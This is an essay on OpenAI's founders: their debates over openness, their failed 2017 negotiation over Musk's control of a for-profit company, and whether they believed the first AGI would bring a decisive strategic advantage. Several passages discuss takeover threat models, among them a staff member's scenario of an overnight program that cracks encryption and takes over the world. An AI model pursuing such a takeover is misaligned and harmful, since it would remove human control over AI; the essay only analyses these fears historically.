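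Openness was useful for hiring. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* was the source of many of Alexander's ideas, explained why later that year in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He observed that AI researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, and that this probably matters most to the most talented young ones. A laboratory that wants to hire them therefore has reason to be open even if it doesn't care about the public good. OpenAI was competing with much richer companies for these researchers.

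Other private messages suggest that the founders never treated openness as a fixed principle. In May 2016 Brockman told Musk that Google's policy staff wanted to speak to him, apparently because they feared OpenAI would persuade the public that closed AI was wrong. Brockman planned to reassure them. The Verge quotes him as saying that he had no problem with people keeping things proprietary and that OpenAI "may even generate revenue" itself one day.

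The founders had planned from the start to hold some work back, but it would be unfair to conclude that they only pretended to believe in openness. Alexander ended his essay by hoping that OpenAI had a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly. He could not have known that Altman had privately proposed one four weeks earlier. The essay is therefore a stronger criticism of OpenAI's public statements than of the founders' private plans.

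### What Sutskever's answer met and what it left standing

If OpenAI stopped publishing before its work became dangerous, Dr. Amoral could not download a finished design. Sutskever's answer also partly addresses Bostrom's main worry, that openness would make the race tighter. A laboratory that is a year ahead of its rivals and needs six months to make its AI safe can do that work and still finish first. If publication cuts its lead to one month, it would lose the race by spending six months on safety, so it may skip the work. Bostrom thought that openness about code and science could have this effect around the time advanced AI arrived, though he judged its short-term effects mostly good. Sutskever's views were similar on both points.

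But Sutskever did not say how OpenAI would know when to stop publishing its research. A slow takeoff would give plenty of warning, but a hard takeoff, the case he was answering, might give almost none, and the important ideas might already be published. Alexander suspected that a few basic principles, enough for an AI as clever as a cow, would be most of what was needed to build a much smarter one. Secrecy might give researchers more time to work on the control problem, but it wouldn't solve it, and it wouldn't slow DeepMind, which could rush regardless of what OpenAI published.

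The most important objection to keeping the science secret comes from the founders' own reasoning that many people should hold comparable AI so that each could check the others. If OpenAI kept the science to itself as AGI approached, nobody outside would have comparable AI when a check mattered most. Sutskever's approach reduced the risk from careless strangers by increasing the power of whoever ran OpenAI.

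Sutskever's reading of "Open" does not remove this difficulty, because sharing the benefits of AI is different from sharing control of it. A single owner of AGI could give everyone free medicine and a comfortable income and still be a dictator, because the people receiving them would have no power to overrule the owner. Altman had written in June 2015 of empowering individuals, but by January 2016 Sutskever was promising only that they would benefit.

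Bostrom suggested a compromise that the founders did not mention in their exchange. He treated openness about code, science, safety methods and goals as separate choices, and thought that openness about safety methods and goals was plausibly good both for people alive today and for future generations. A laboratory could keep its most dangerous code secret and still let outsiders contribute to its safety work and supervise its plans. Outsiders would also need the power to stop those plans. The closest the founders' 2015 proposals came to this was two outside directors, whom the three insiders would choose and could outvote.

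## Why did the founders fall out over control in 2017?

In the summer of 2017 the founders concluded that OpenAI needed far more money than donors would give, so they decided to set up a for-profit company. It would need owners, a chief executive and a board with legal powers. The 2015 plans were vague about who could overrule the people in charge of AGI, and now the founders had to put an answer in a contract. They tried for ten weeks to agree on one but failed.

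### Why they wanted a company

The cost of computers put pressure on the founders. In an update of 12 June 2017 that OpenAI later published, Sutskever told Musk that researchers had learned to use hundreds of chips together on one experiment. Until then, a large cluster had let a laboratory run more experiments but could not make a single big one finish sooner, so a university could still compete with Google. Now the smallest competitive cluster was 10 to 100 times larger, he wrote, and OpenAI needed ten times as many GPUs within two months. In his July memo on computing power, he guessed that the hardware for AGI would cost less than $10 billion. Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in all, less than half a per cent of $10 billion.

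The idea of a for-profit company came up on 13 July, when Brockman and Musk were discussing a merger with Cerebras, a start-up designing AI chips. By Brockman's account that evening, Musk said that a nonprofit had definitely been right early on but might not be right now. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. Eight days later Musk sent them an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and called it perhaps another reason "to change course". Brockman replied that from 2018 OpenAI should be a for-profit company working on both AI research and hardware.

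So nobody had to persuade Musk to form a company. Reuters' *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print'* (2026) reports that he told the court he had known about these early discussions, but that Altman had reassured him OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. That is possible, because the plan was to keep the nonprofit alongside the company. On a call in September 2017, according to notes OpenAI published, Musk said the nonprofit should still exist "in some form" and the new company should be essentially philanthropic. Sutskever disliked the idea of an ordinary corporation because it would not be bound to the mission.

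The founders favoured a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. Musk had his wealth manager, Jared Birchall, register one on 15 September as Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies. But the board and the chief executive would still decide what the public purpose required.

### What Musk asked for

Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own more than half of the shares. On 4 September, Zilis and Brockman exchanged text messages in which one of them described him as "fairly non-negotiable" about a stake of 50–60%. OpenAI attributes the line to Zilis, but it reads like an answer to questions she had just asked, so Brockman may have written it. OpenAI says that Musk told the others on a call that he did not care about equity personally but needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. A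 55% stake would have been worth that much once the company was worth about $145 billion. In OpenAI's later account, he said he needed full control because not having it had hurt him in the past.

Altman also wanted to be chief executive, as Fortune (2026) reported from the trial, so Brockman and Sutskever had to choose between him and Musk. In late August the founders met to discuss the company. TechCrunch's *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports that Musk had just given each of his co-founders a Tesla Model 3, which Brockman took as an attempt to win their favor. Musk told the jury that he had paid full price for the cars. Sutskever brought a painting of a Tesla in return.

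Brockman's testimony is the main source for what happened next. According to WIRED's *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’*, he and Sutskever objected to giving Musk control and proposed sharing it. NeuronFeed, a news aggregator, reports that they also proposed equal shares in the company. Musk thought for several minutes, then refused and stormed around the table. Brockman thought Musk was going to hit him. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman testifies that Elon Musk demanded full control* (2026) adds that Musk took the painting and asked Brockman, "When will you be departing OpenAI?" Musk said he would stop funding the nonprofit until Brockman and Sutskever quit. Zilis called them that night to say it was not over.

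Brockman may have made the scene more dramatic than it was. His account of the money is easier to believe, since OpenAI had said in March 2024 that Musk withheld funding in the middle of the talks and that the investor Reid Hoffman covered the gap. In an email of 20 September 2017, Musk himself threatened to stop funding OpenAI.

Just after midnight on 28 August, Zilis sent Musk notes of her conversation that weekend with Brockman and Sutskever. Press reports date the meeting with the painting only to late August, so she may have written the notes shortly before or shortly after it. She arranged what the two men had told her as seven unanswered questions and said she was not advocating any of it. She thought they would not compromise on an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI if the company created it. Power over the company had to be distributed after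 the first two or three years, regardless of what happened to any of them.

Until then, they were ready to give Musk a great deal of control. Zilis thought they would accept near-full control for him if he spent five to ten hours a week on the company and they could overrule him in extreme cases when everyone else disagreed. They would also let him spend less time in exchange for less control, but they would not give him more control for less time, because they feared he wouldn't have time to hear what he needed to know before deciding.

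According to the notes, Brockman's instinct was still to split the shares equally, which fits what he reportedly proposed at the meeting. Zilis disagreed and thought Brockman and Sutskever would each settle for slightly more than a tenth of Musk's stake, or about 6% each if Musk had 55%. They also wanted to raise much more than $100 million at the start, because the data centre alone would cost that much.

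Musk replied seven minutes later that this was very annoying and that Zilis should encourage them to start a company. "I've had enough," he wrote. But going by these notes, the two sides were closer than his anger suggests. Brockman and Sutskever were willing to let Musk run the company at first, and he said he did not want to run it forever, but they disagreed about whether anything would force him to stop.

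### Who could outvote whom

In the version that Brockman and Zilis discussed on 4 September, the board would hold all power, and Musk would always have three seats or a quarter of the total, whichever was more. They expected the board to grow quickly to at least seven members. With three of seven seats, Musk would have needed at least one ally to pass anything. Zilis asked what would happen on a board with an even number of members, where a tied vote might mean no action. With six directors, for example, Musk's three could have blocked any proposal.

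Musk emailed Sutskever a different plan on 13 September. Investors in the first funding round would appoint four directors, and Musk would hold most of those investors' shares. Common stockholders would elect three more directors, in practice Sutskever, Brockman and Altman. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He wanted the board to grow to 12 people, or probably 16 if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world".

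| Stage | Musk's seats | All seats | Musk's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 September version | 3 | 7 | 43% |
| 13 September version, at the start | 4 | 7 | 57% |
| After one new director | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| At 12 directors | 4 | 12 | 33% |
| At 16 directors | 4 | 16 | 25% |

Musk called 25% his minimum comfort level. He counted his four seats and his partners' three as a combined seven votes out of sixteen, and wrote that if everybody else they had invited was against them, "we should probably lose". Adding a single director would also have ended his four-to-three majority, leaving him with exactly half the votes.

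The problem was the rule for adding that director. Musk proposed that any new director would need the consent of all but one of the existing directors. On a board of seven, six would have to agree, so any two could block an appointment. If Musk's four appointees voted together, they could have kept the board at seven for as long as he liked, preserving the majority that expansion was supposed to end. Even if the board had grown, two of them could have blocked any later candidate he disliked.

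Removing a director would also have required all but one of the votes, so Musk could not have removed Brockman from the board unless both Sutskever and Altman agreed. Even with this protection, the other founders would still have been a minority.

This calculation uses terms that Musk called approximate. He wrote that he was "super tired" and did not want to overcomplicate things. Lawyers might have added a deadline for expanding the board. His appointees might also have disagreed with him, and he did not expect to name them all immediately. Still, he could have filled the empty seats whenever he needed the votes, and his email set no deadline for giving up the majority.

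### The case for letting Musk run it at first

Musk's position was more reasonable than the word "dictatorship" suggests. Many start-ups begin under one person's control, and investors usually get votes in return for their money. Musk was OpenAI's biggest backer and expected to supply most of the first investment in the company. OpenAI was trying to catch a competitor with far greater resources, and a board split between supporters of Musk and of Altman could have wasted months. Someone had to make the final decisions, and Musk had built two large companies in industries where newcomers usually fail.

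Musk also expected his control to fade. Ortutay (2026), in *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*, reports his testimony that new shareholders would have diluted his stake, as they had at Tesla, where he once had a majority and now has about 15%. Suppose he had started with 55% of OpenAI's company, and the company had sold a fifth of itself to new investors in each funding round. He would have had 44% after one round and about 14% after six. If AGI needed billions of dollars' worth of hardware, OpenAI would probably have needed many rounds.

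Sutskever and Brockman could have left OpenAI, which had 55 employees in July 2017, and Musk might then have controlled little more than an office and some computers. Musk told Sutskever that boards of good, smart people almost never have a real battle decided by one vote. He himself proposed a board of 16 that could outvote him and his partners combined, which would be odd if he planned to rule indefinitely.

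The best argument for accepting Musk's terms was that his money and energy would make OpenAI more likely to reach AGI before Google. Suppose, to invent some figures, that OpenAI had a 10% chance of getting there first without Musk and a 30% chance with him, and that OpenAI without him would pose no danger of dictatorship. Accepting him would then lower Google's chance of coming first by 20 percentage points, and would reduce the total risk of dictatorship as long as he was less than two-thirds as likely to become a dictator as whoever controlled Google's AGI. None of the founders is known to have done this calculation, but anyone who shared Musk's beliefs about Page and Hassabis could have made him chief executive with a clear conscience.

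Nothing in the plan obliged Musk to step back. Selling shares to newcomers would have reduced his percentage of the company, but the right to appoint four directors belonged to the first-round investors, and his email did not tie that right to how much they still owned. Tesla is not a very reassuring example either, because he was still running it with a 15% stake.

Altman testified that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but would not commit to that in a contract, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). If this is true, it is the most damaging fact against Musk. If he meant to step back, he would have given up little by agreeing to a written end date, the one thing Brockman and Sutskever had called essential in August. Altman was a defendant whose honesty Musk's lawyers were attacking, so his word alone should not settle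 the question. But the surviving emails contain no binding time limit from Musk, and OpenAI's side told the court that he had given no assurances about giving up his majority on the board.

According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, Altman doubted the promise because, in his experience with start-ups, leaders rarely gave up power over a successful company. "My belief is he wanted to have long-term control," Altman said of Musk. Altman had seen many founders at Y Combinator, so his generalisation deserves some weight, but he was also competing with Musk to be chief executive at the time.

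Even a sincere promise would not have settled who would control OpenAI if Musk died. Altman told the jury that his co-founders once asked Musk about this, and called the answer "hair-raising". In Bloomberg's version, Musk said he had not thought about it a ton, "but maybe I should pass it to my children". In the Associated Press report on Click2Houston (2026), Altman recalled him saying that maybe "control of OpenAI should pass to my children". Quartz (2026) describes the answer as little more than a shrug. OpenAI's account in January had sounded worse. It said Musk had surprised the others by talking about his children controlling AGI.

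All these accounts come from Musk's opponents, and none of the founders' published emails from that autumn seems to record the remark. If he did say it, an offhand reply to an unexpected question is weak evidence that he planned a dynasty, and people often leave their shares to their children. But his heirs might not feel bound by a promise he had made to give up power later. Musk's answer did not give Brockman and Sutskever what they had asked for in August, a guarantee that would hold whatever happened to anyone.

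### The email of 20 September

By 19 September, Brockman and Sutskever were close to accepting. They were considering their final commitment, which involved a non-solicit agreement (usually a promise not to recruit former colleagues after leaving). The next day, they sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that if the project succeeded, this negotiation would prove to be "the highest stakes conversation the world has seen".

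The letter is a strange refusal because in most of it they appeal to Musk to carry on. They told him they wanted to work with him so much that they would give up equity and personal control and make themselves easy to fire. But they could no longer accept a structure that gave him a path to sole control of AGI. They gave three reasons. The one about whether Musk's good intentions would last looks the weakest, but it may be the hardest to answer.

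Musk had told them that he did not want to control the final AGI. They seem to have believed him, but they feared he would keep control anyway once the company made real progress, "despite current intent to the contrary". Their evidence was his behaviour in the talks, where he had said he needed to be chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, though he had also said he hated the job. This is weak evidence, since a founder might want clear authority for ordinary reasons.

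The objection to Musk's control holds even if he has a good character. Control of OpenAI was worth fairly little in 2017, so it was easy to offer to give it up one day. Close to AGI, the same control might be worth more than anything anyone has ever owned, and its holder might honestly believe that nobody else was fit to have it. Altman made a similar point at the trial, when he said that Musk trusted only himself to make decisions. The objection applies just as well to Altman, and to Brockman and Sutskever themselves.

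Musk had also told the pair that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, writing that once the company was actually on track to AGI, it would be "much more important than any individual". They did not explain why, but the reasons are easy to infer. In 2017 much of OpenAI's value lay in what its researchers knew. Near AGI, the company would own the computers and the trained programs, and the programs might soon do the researchers' work. Anyone who resigned in protest would give up their influence and leave Musk in control of both.

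A non-solicit agreement would have weakened the threat of resignation further, because those who left could not easily have taken their colleagues with them. Musk's co-founders also had some warning about what leaving might be like. According to OpenAI, Musk had asked them to check references with people who had worked closely with him, and one said he tended to vilify those who quit his companies. A mass resignation might still have hurt Musk, even at a late stage, but many people would have had to act together when staying was most tempting.

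Their third reason made the email famous. They shared Musk's fear of a dictatorship under Hassabis, so they argued that it made no sense to give Musk the same opportunity, "especially given that we can create some other structure" that would prevent it. Musk had treated the danger as a matter of who was in charge. They replied that it depended on the company's rules, which could keep any one man from having that much power, so nobody would have to decide whether Musk was a better man than Hassabis.

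Their argument had a gap because they did not say what the other structure was. The ironclad time limit from August might have been part of it, but they did not mention it again. A structure with no single person in charge also had to attract billions of dollars and move quickly enough to compete with Google. If it failed at either, Musk could say they had avoided one possible dictator but made way for another. A board without a dictator can also still be a small group with unchecked power, as the five people in Altman's 2015 plan would have been.

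They added two smaller worries about Musk. If the founders bought Cerebras, they expected to do so through Tesla, whose duty to maximise shareholder returns differed from OpenAI's mission. They also thought the nonprofit had worked because Altman acted as a counterbalance to Musk, and admitted that they were much worse at this. They wrote that they had been ready to sweep the question of long-term control "under the rug", while Altman stood his ground.

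Yet they did not fully trust Altman either. They wrote that they did not understand his "cost function", a machine-learning term for the score that engineers train a program to minimise. They meant that they did not know what he really wanted. They could not see why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and said that his stated reasons had changed. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it connected to his political goals, which they did not describe.

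ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reported these doubts about Altman in December 2024, but people who quote the line about dictatorship usually leave them out. Brockman and Sutskever found Musk too powerful under the proposed terms and Altman hard to read, so their email was not a choice of Altman over Musk. Sutskever also testified in May 2026, but Bloomberg's report of his testimony covers his concerns about Altman in 2023, not these weeks in 2017.

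They were hardest on themselves. They admitted letting the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and not pushing Musk on control because they thought their equity was good enough. They said they had also been careless about what control would mean for the world, because it seemed so hubristic to take success seriously. They compared this with AI experts who dismiss safety because they don't really believe they will build AGI. The comparison is fair and suggests that, for much of the summer, two of the people most worried about AGI had negotiated as though OpenAI were a normal start-up.

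### Musk's reply and the aftermath

Musk replied nine minutes later: "Guys, I've had enough. This is the final straw." He said they could either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he would not fund it until they had firmly committed to staying. Otherwise, he wrote, he would be a fool "essentially providing free funding" for them to create a start-up. He ended, "Discussions are over." He later wrote that this was not an ultimatum to accept the earlier terms, which were off the table.

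Musk complained about loyalty and did not respond to any of their arguments about AGI. He repeated the complaint at the trial. He read aloud their sentence saying that absolute control was extremely important to him, and testified that they "were frankly not being entirely honest with me", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders*. In Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026), he says that they had gone back on what they had agreed, and that they really wanted a for-profit company in which they owned as much as possible.

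Musk had some grounds for feeling betrayed. A week earlier he had praised the quality of their discussions and had "a really good feeling about this". They admitted in the email that they had not been fully open about their views and had been thinking about money. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt later told the jury that the other founders had refused to give one person control of AI, but he did not mention that two of them had come close to doing so.

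The objection cannot have been entirely new to Musk. Zilis had sent him Brockman and Sutskever's central demand on 28 August, and by Brockman's account the two men had refused him sole control in person at about the same time. Yet they wrote on 20 September that they had never raised their important concerns with him or Altman. Musk may have thought that they had given way by then. The claim that they only wanted more shares is hard to reconcile with their offer to give up their equity, though Musk never tested whether they meant the offer.

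Brockman and Sutskever rejected Musk's proposed structure, but they asked all four to meet that same day to work out another. Musk then ended the talks, so OpenAI is only partly right to describe the outcome as its own rejection of his terms.

Altman replied with one sentence, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" He did not answer any of the questions about his motives. OpenAI's reprint timestamps every reply 2:17 p.m., but the court exhibit puts Altman's at 9:17 the next morning, so he probably had a night to think.

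On 22 September Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with the nonprofit, and knew they would have to guarantee not to go off and do something else. Musk replied "Ok". That evening she told him that Altman was happy to keep the nonprofit but had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, whose messages he had found inconsistent and at times childish. Altman was going to step away for ten days to think about how far he could trust them and how much he wanted to work with them. It also bothered him that they had kept the whole staff informed about the negotiation.

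OpenAI's need for money had not shrunk since July. Zilis reported that Brockman and Sutskever thought a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. Altman also told her that the plan for a company had irked a donor named Holden, presumably Holden Karnofsky of the grant-making group Open Philanthropy. The donor might give more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit, and Altman mentioned $100 million, but the donor had made no firm commitment. Even $100 million would have been a hundredth of Sutskever's upper estimate of the hardware cost.

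The argument about control continued after the plan for a for-profit company failed. In early October, by OpenAI's account, Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever that Musk wanted them to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for some time and signing a non-solicit agreement. They never agreed, and Brockman's journal shows that in November they still wanted a for-profit company. Zilis said a for-profit with Musk might be possible, but not for another six to nine months. A few weeks later Musk called the plan's failure a happy accident, saying the company could never have raised enough money, and began urging them to merge OpenAI into Tesla.

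## Did the founders think the first AGI would give a decisive lead?

The founders' quarrel over control makes sense only if they thought AGI would give its owner enormous power. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Musk and Altman had both read, calls the extreme case a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for "complete world domination". None of the four seems to have used the phrase in the published emails. They never set out in one place what the first AGI would do for its owner, but they left scattered remarks about chips, money, China and Google.

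Those remarks are easy to overinterpret because they could reflect any of three beliefs. Someone could think being first matters but still expect rivals to catch up, as the United States did when it put a satellite into orbit less than four months after the Soviet Union launched the first one in October 1957. Someone could also think rivals would never catch up but not expect the leader to rule. ASML, a Dutch company, has no competitor in the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, but it still has to obey Dutch law. Only the third belief, that the leader could rule, matches Bostrom's definition. Even a short lead might be enough for that, if the leader used it to stop everybody else.

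According to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, ruling the world may be much harder than destroying it, because a ruler might have to withstand every attack that rivals could make now or later. A careless laboratory could cause a catastrophe with one mistake. The founders worried about both outcomes, so a remark about everybody dying is not evidence that they expected anybody to rule.

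Stuart Russell, Musk's expert witness, argued at the trial in May 2026 that the first company to develop AGI "would have a very big advantage" and that its lead would keep growing (Jamaica Gleaner, *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial*, 2026). Musk's lawyers were paying him $5,000 an hour, though many others in the field share his view. According to eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case*, he was not there to review OpenAI's documents in detail.

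Russell was giving an expert opinion about AGI, so his testimony isn't evidence of what four people thought in 2017. But it helps explain why their beliefs matter even if they were wrong. According to eWeek, companies that expect the first AGI to bring a decisive advantage will think it risky to slow down.

The founders' own words support a different answer for each of them:

| | Being first matters | Nobody could catch the leader | The leader could rule |
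|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | Strong evidence | Some evidence: he hoped to secure such a lead with chips | Strong evidence that he thought it possible, from September 2017 |
| Musk | Strong evidence | Fairly strong evidence, about Google | Some evidence, mixed with a fear of extinction |
| Brockman | Strong evidence | Little evidence | Strong evidence that he thought it possible, from September 2017 |
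| Altman | Fairly strong evidence | Almost none | Little from the time |

### Sutskever

On 12 July 2017 Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman a memo headed "The business of building AGI", which is the closest the correspondence comes to a theory of how somebody would build AGI first. He thought that AI had needed better computers, and that neural networks, one of the oldest and simplest ideas in the field, had been right all along. People usually decide that a problem is hard, he wrote, because clever people have failed at it for a long time. He compared a slow computer to a particle accelerator that is too small for even a brilliant physicist to discover how the universe works.

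He supported this by observing that breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. If an experiment takes longer, researchers can't keep everything in their heads and improve on it, and if it takes less time, they use a bigger model. So hardware speed limits what anyone can discover in a given year, and a laboratory with faster machines can make discoveries that others can't yet.

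Sutskever saw good reason to believe that hardware for neural networks would become ten times faster every year for the next four or five years, which would make it 10,000 times faster after four years. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, would have given a factor of four over the same four years. Sutskever wrote that the world was "not prepared" for the change.

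Within three years, he expected AI to solve robotics completely, prove a long-standing theorem and win programming competitions consistently. He also expected convincing chatbots, though none that would pass the Turing test. In as little as four years, a single overnight experiment might use so much computing power that there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", given the right algorithm. He thought researchers would find the algorithm after another two to four years of experiments, which puts AGI between 2023 and 2025 on his fastest schedule.

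The forecast was too optimistic about robotics, which nobody had completely solved by July 2020. Sutskever also had a reason to sound optimistic, since he was explaining to OpenAI's main donor why it needed far more money. But he gave dates and named achievements that Musk could check within three years, which would have been an odd choice if he was exaggerating. He probably did think that OpenAI might see AGI within the decade.

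He also estimated that the hardware would cost less than $10 billion. If it had cost a trillion dollars, only governments could have built AGI, and the founders' worries about Hassabis or Musk would have made little sense. At $10 billion, a rich company could pay for it alone. Alphabet made a profit of about $20 billion in 2016, so the hardware would have cost it about six months of earnings. But several other companies could have afforded it too, which would have made it harder to keep rivals out.

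Sutskever wanted OpenAI to get chips that others could not buy. As modest first steps, he proposed that OpenAI have the best AI results each year, grow to 200 people by January 2020, and increase its GPUs from 600 to 5,000 as soon as possible, for at most $12 million plus running costs. The "overwhelming hardware advantage" depended on better chips. A card that one supplier hoped to build within two years would put OpenAI "on an almost equal footing with Google". Sutskever wanted exclusive access to the Cerebras design because, if it was real, it was far ahead of both that card and Google's chips.

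Equal access to the best chips would have been enough for OpenAI to balance Google. Exclusive access would also have kept those chips from every university and start-up, including those nobody saw as a threat. This is the best evidence that a founder wanted a lead that others could not close.

It also marks a change in Sutskever's thinking. In February 2016 he had told Musk that big computer clusters mattered less than powerful ideas from top people. Researchers publish their work and change jobs, so a lead in ideas is harder to keep than a lead in hardware, which lasts until somebody else builds hardware as good. So by the summer of 2017 he had a better reason to think that a leader could stay ahead, though he never wrote that it would.

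His own forecast suggests that a lead might be short. If everybody's hardware improves tenfold each year, a laboratory with a hundred times as much computing power as its rivals is only two years ahead of them. That lead would be decisive only if AGI arrived during those two years and its owner used it to do something the others could not undo.

Sutskever may have had a reason to expect that. A month earlier, in an update that OpenAI also published, he had called self-play, in which programs learn by competing with one another, a key path to AGI. He wrote that the programs give each other exactly the right level of challenge however clever they are, so the way to succeed is to become "more and more intelligent, without bound". A laboratory using this method would still have suitable opponents for its programs after they passed human ability, and with more computers it could presumably go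 further than its rivals. But Sutskever was describing a research method, and did not say that such intelligence would bring unlimited power.

His hope of setting the "initial conditions" for AGI suggests he thought that what happened at the start would shape what followed, perhaps permanently. Someone who believed that could still plan to share AGI the next day. The memo does not discuss ruling, and Sutskever and Brockman later admitted that they had been careless about what control would mean for the world. Sutskever clearly treated the owner of AGI as a possible ruler only in his and Brockman's email of 20 September, which warned that Musk could become a dictator. He presented this danger as serious enough to risk losing Musk over, but did not say how likely it was.

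### Musk

Musk wrote the most alarming things about Google, usually while asking his partners to do something. The Chinese plan he wrote about on 21 July 2017 aimed to match American AI facilities by 2020, and covered farming and manufacturing as well as internal security and surveillance. Musk predicted that China would do whatever it took to get OpenAI's work, which implies that he thought the work would be immensely valuable. His prediction also implies that the first laboratory to build AGI might not keep it to itself for long, since a thief with enough computers would catch up by copying the program.

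Musk was alarmed again on 31 January 2018, when Karpathy, by then at Tesla, sent him a chart of how many papers each institution had submitted to ICLR, a leading conference on neural networks. Google had 83, while Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT had between 20 and 30 each. Karpathy called the count an imperfect measure, because some companies care less about publishing. Musk forwarded the chart to his three partners 42 minutes later. He wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that without immediate and dramatic action "everyone except for Google will be consigned to irrelevance".

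That doesn't necessarily show a belief in a lead nobody could close, though it sounds like one. Companies become irrelevant when they lose a market, and people can be irrelevant to AI research without anybody ruling them. Musk had also not given up. He refused to support a plan to raise money by selling a digital currency, but he still saw two paths, a major expansion of OpenAI or of Tesla's AI work, and "perhaps both simultaneously."

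Just before midnight Karpathy sent Musk a longer email, which is among the court exhibits. He wrote that DeepMind's operating costs had been about $250 million in 2016, not counting computers, and might now be half a billion a year. Even if DeepMind earned nothing, that was cheap for a parent company making $20 billion. He strongly suspected that computing power was necessary for AGI and possibly sufficient. The main algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s, and he called improvements to them "inert" without scale.

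If Karpathy was right, the company with the most money and computers would win, and a cleverer competitor could not stop it. He thought OpenAI could not raise enough money on its own, so he proposed attaching it to Tesla, which would be its "cash cow". He believed Tesla could have self-driving cars working in two or three years, sell a great many and pay for AI research with the profits. He saw no other plan that might reach Google's scale within a decade.

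Musk sent this to Sutskever and Brockman at 3:52 the next morning and said that Karpathy was "exactly right". Fourteen hours earlier he had offered two paths, but now he offered only Tesla. Even with Tesla, he wrote, the probability of being a "counterweight to Google" was small, though not zero. OpenAI's lawyer read from this email at the trial. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, he also pointed to emails in which Musk said he would try to move people from OpenAI to Tesla. Musk stood to gain from his partners' despair, so some of the certainty he expressed was probably meant to persuade them.

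The word "counterweight" doesn't fit the belief that the first AGI takes everything. If the leader can rule as soon as it has AGI, a laboratory that gets there six months later can't balance its power. Musk used a similar word under oath in 2026, when he said he had wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, the Jamaica Gleaner reports. He may have meant a rival that would reach AGI at about the same time. Or he may have sometimes thought of AI as ordinary industrial competition and sometimes as a struggle for the world, which is how his emails read.

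Two witnesses described what Musk said when he left. OpenAI dates his farewell meeting with the staff to 20 February 2018. KTVU's account of Brockman's testimony gives 18 February, which is less likely because it was a Sunday. Joshua Achiam, who had joined OpenAI as an intern the previous September and is now its chief futurist, was there with about 50 or 60 colleagues. According to Local News Matters, Achiam recalled Musk saying that he was unhappy with OpenAI's progress against DeepMind and wanted to go his own way to move faster.

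Achiam told the jury that Musk seemed to want to build AGI very fast because he was "very worried" that somebody else would do the wrong thing with it. Several safety staff asked about the risks of starting a race. Achiam told Musk that racing was unsafe when they knew so little about AGI, and Musk called him a "jackass".

Achiam explained his objection by describing a scenario very close to a decisive strategic advantage. Researchers would leave a program running overnight and find the next morning that it was clever enough to "crack encryption and take over the world". He said that nobody at OpenAI knew then whether this was science fiction, so at least one member of the staff took an overnight takeover seriously in early 2018. But he was giving his own reasons, and did not say that Musk had described such a scenario. Achiam also described the program itself taking over, which might not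 leave its owner in charge.

Brockman remembered Musk saying at the meeting that he would not work on safety because catching up mattered most. In Brockman's account, quoted by KTVU, Musk said, "If the sheep are dictating safety and the wolves are not, there's no purpose." On this reasoning, rules protect nobody unless the strongest laboratory follows them, which explains why a man afraid of AI would hurry to build it. It also implies that the leading laboratory determines how safe everyone else is, though it could do that without governing anybody.

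Both witnesses had reasons to make Musk look reckless. Brockman was a defendant, and Achiam admitted to holding OpenAI shares, which KTVU reported were worth more than $50 million. Musk's own emails from that winter support their testimony that he wanted to catch up quickly, but Brockman is the only source for his reported refusal to work on safety.

When Musk left, by OpenAI's account, he told the staff to pursue the path they saw to raising billions a year. On 26 December 2018 he wrote to his partners under the heading "I feel I should reiterate". He put OpenAI's chance of being relevant to DeepMind and Google at 0%, not 1%, unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. Several hundred million dollars would not be enough, he wrote, and OpenAI needed billions a year immediately "or forget it". He compared OpenAI with Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, which he thought was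 hopelessly behind SpaceX.

He also wrote, "Unfortunately, humanity's future is in the hands of", followed by a name that OpenAI blacked out. He had just mentioned DeepMind and Google, so he probably meant one of them or somebody who ran them. This is one of the strongest statements in the correspondence about what the leading AGI developer would gain, but it is ambiguous. It could mean that the developer would rule humanity, or only that everyone's safety would depend on what the developer did. Musk's worst case at the trial was "that AI kills everyone", which a careless developer could cause without ruling anyone.

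His clearest remark about power is in an email from the September 2017 negotiation. He wrote that the board might end up deciding the fate of the world, and he wanted every director to have "strong & sensible morals". He evidently thought it possible that a few people would make decisions for everyone, although he wrote this late at night and phrased it conditionally.

Musk's words suggest he strongly believed that it mattered who built AGI first, and fairly strongly that Google was already almost out of reach. They suggest he believed less strongly that the winner could rule. He was also wrong about Google, or at least too certain. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and more later, the sort of change in resources Musk had demanded, and OpenAI caught up. Google's lead had been in research and money, before anybody had AGI. A lead that included AGI itself might be harder to close,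 as Russell argued, but Musk had called it hopeless to close even the lead Google already had.

### Brockman

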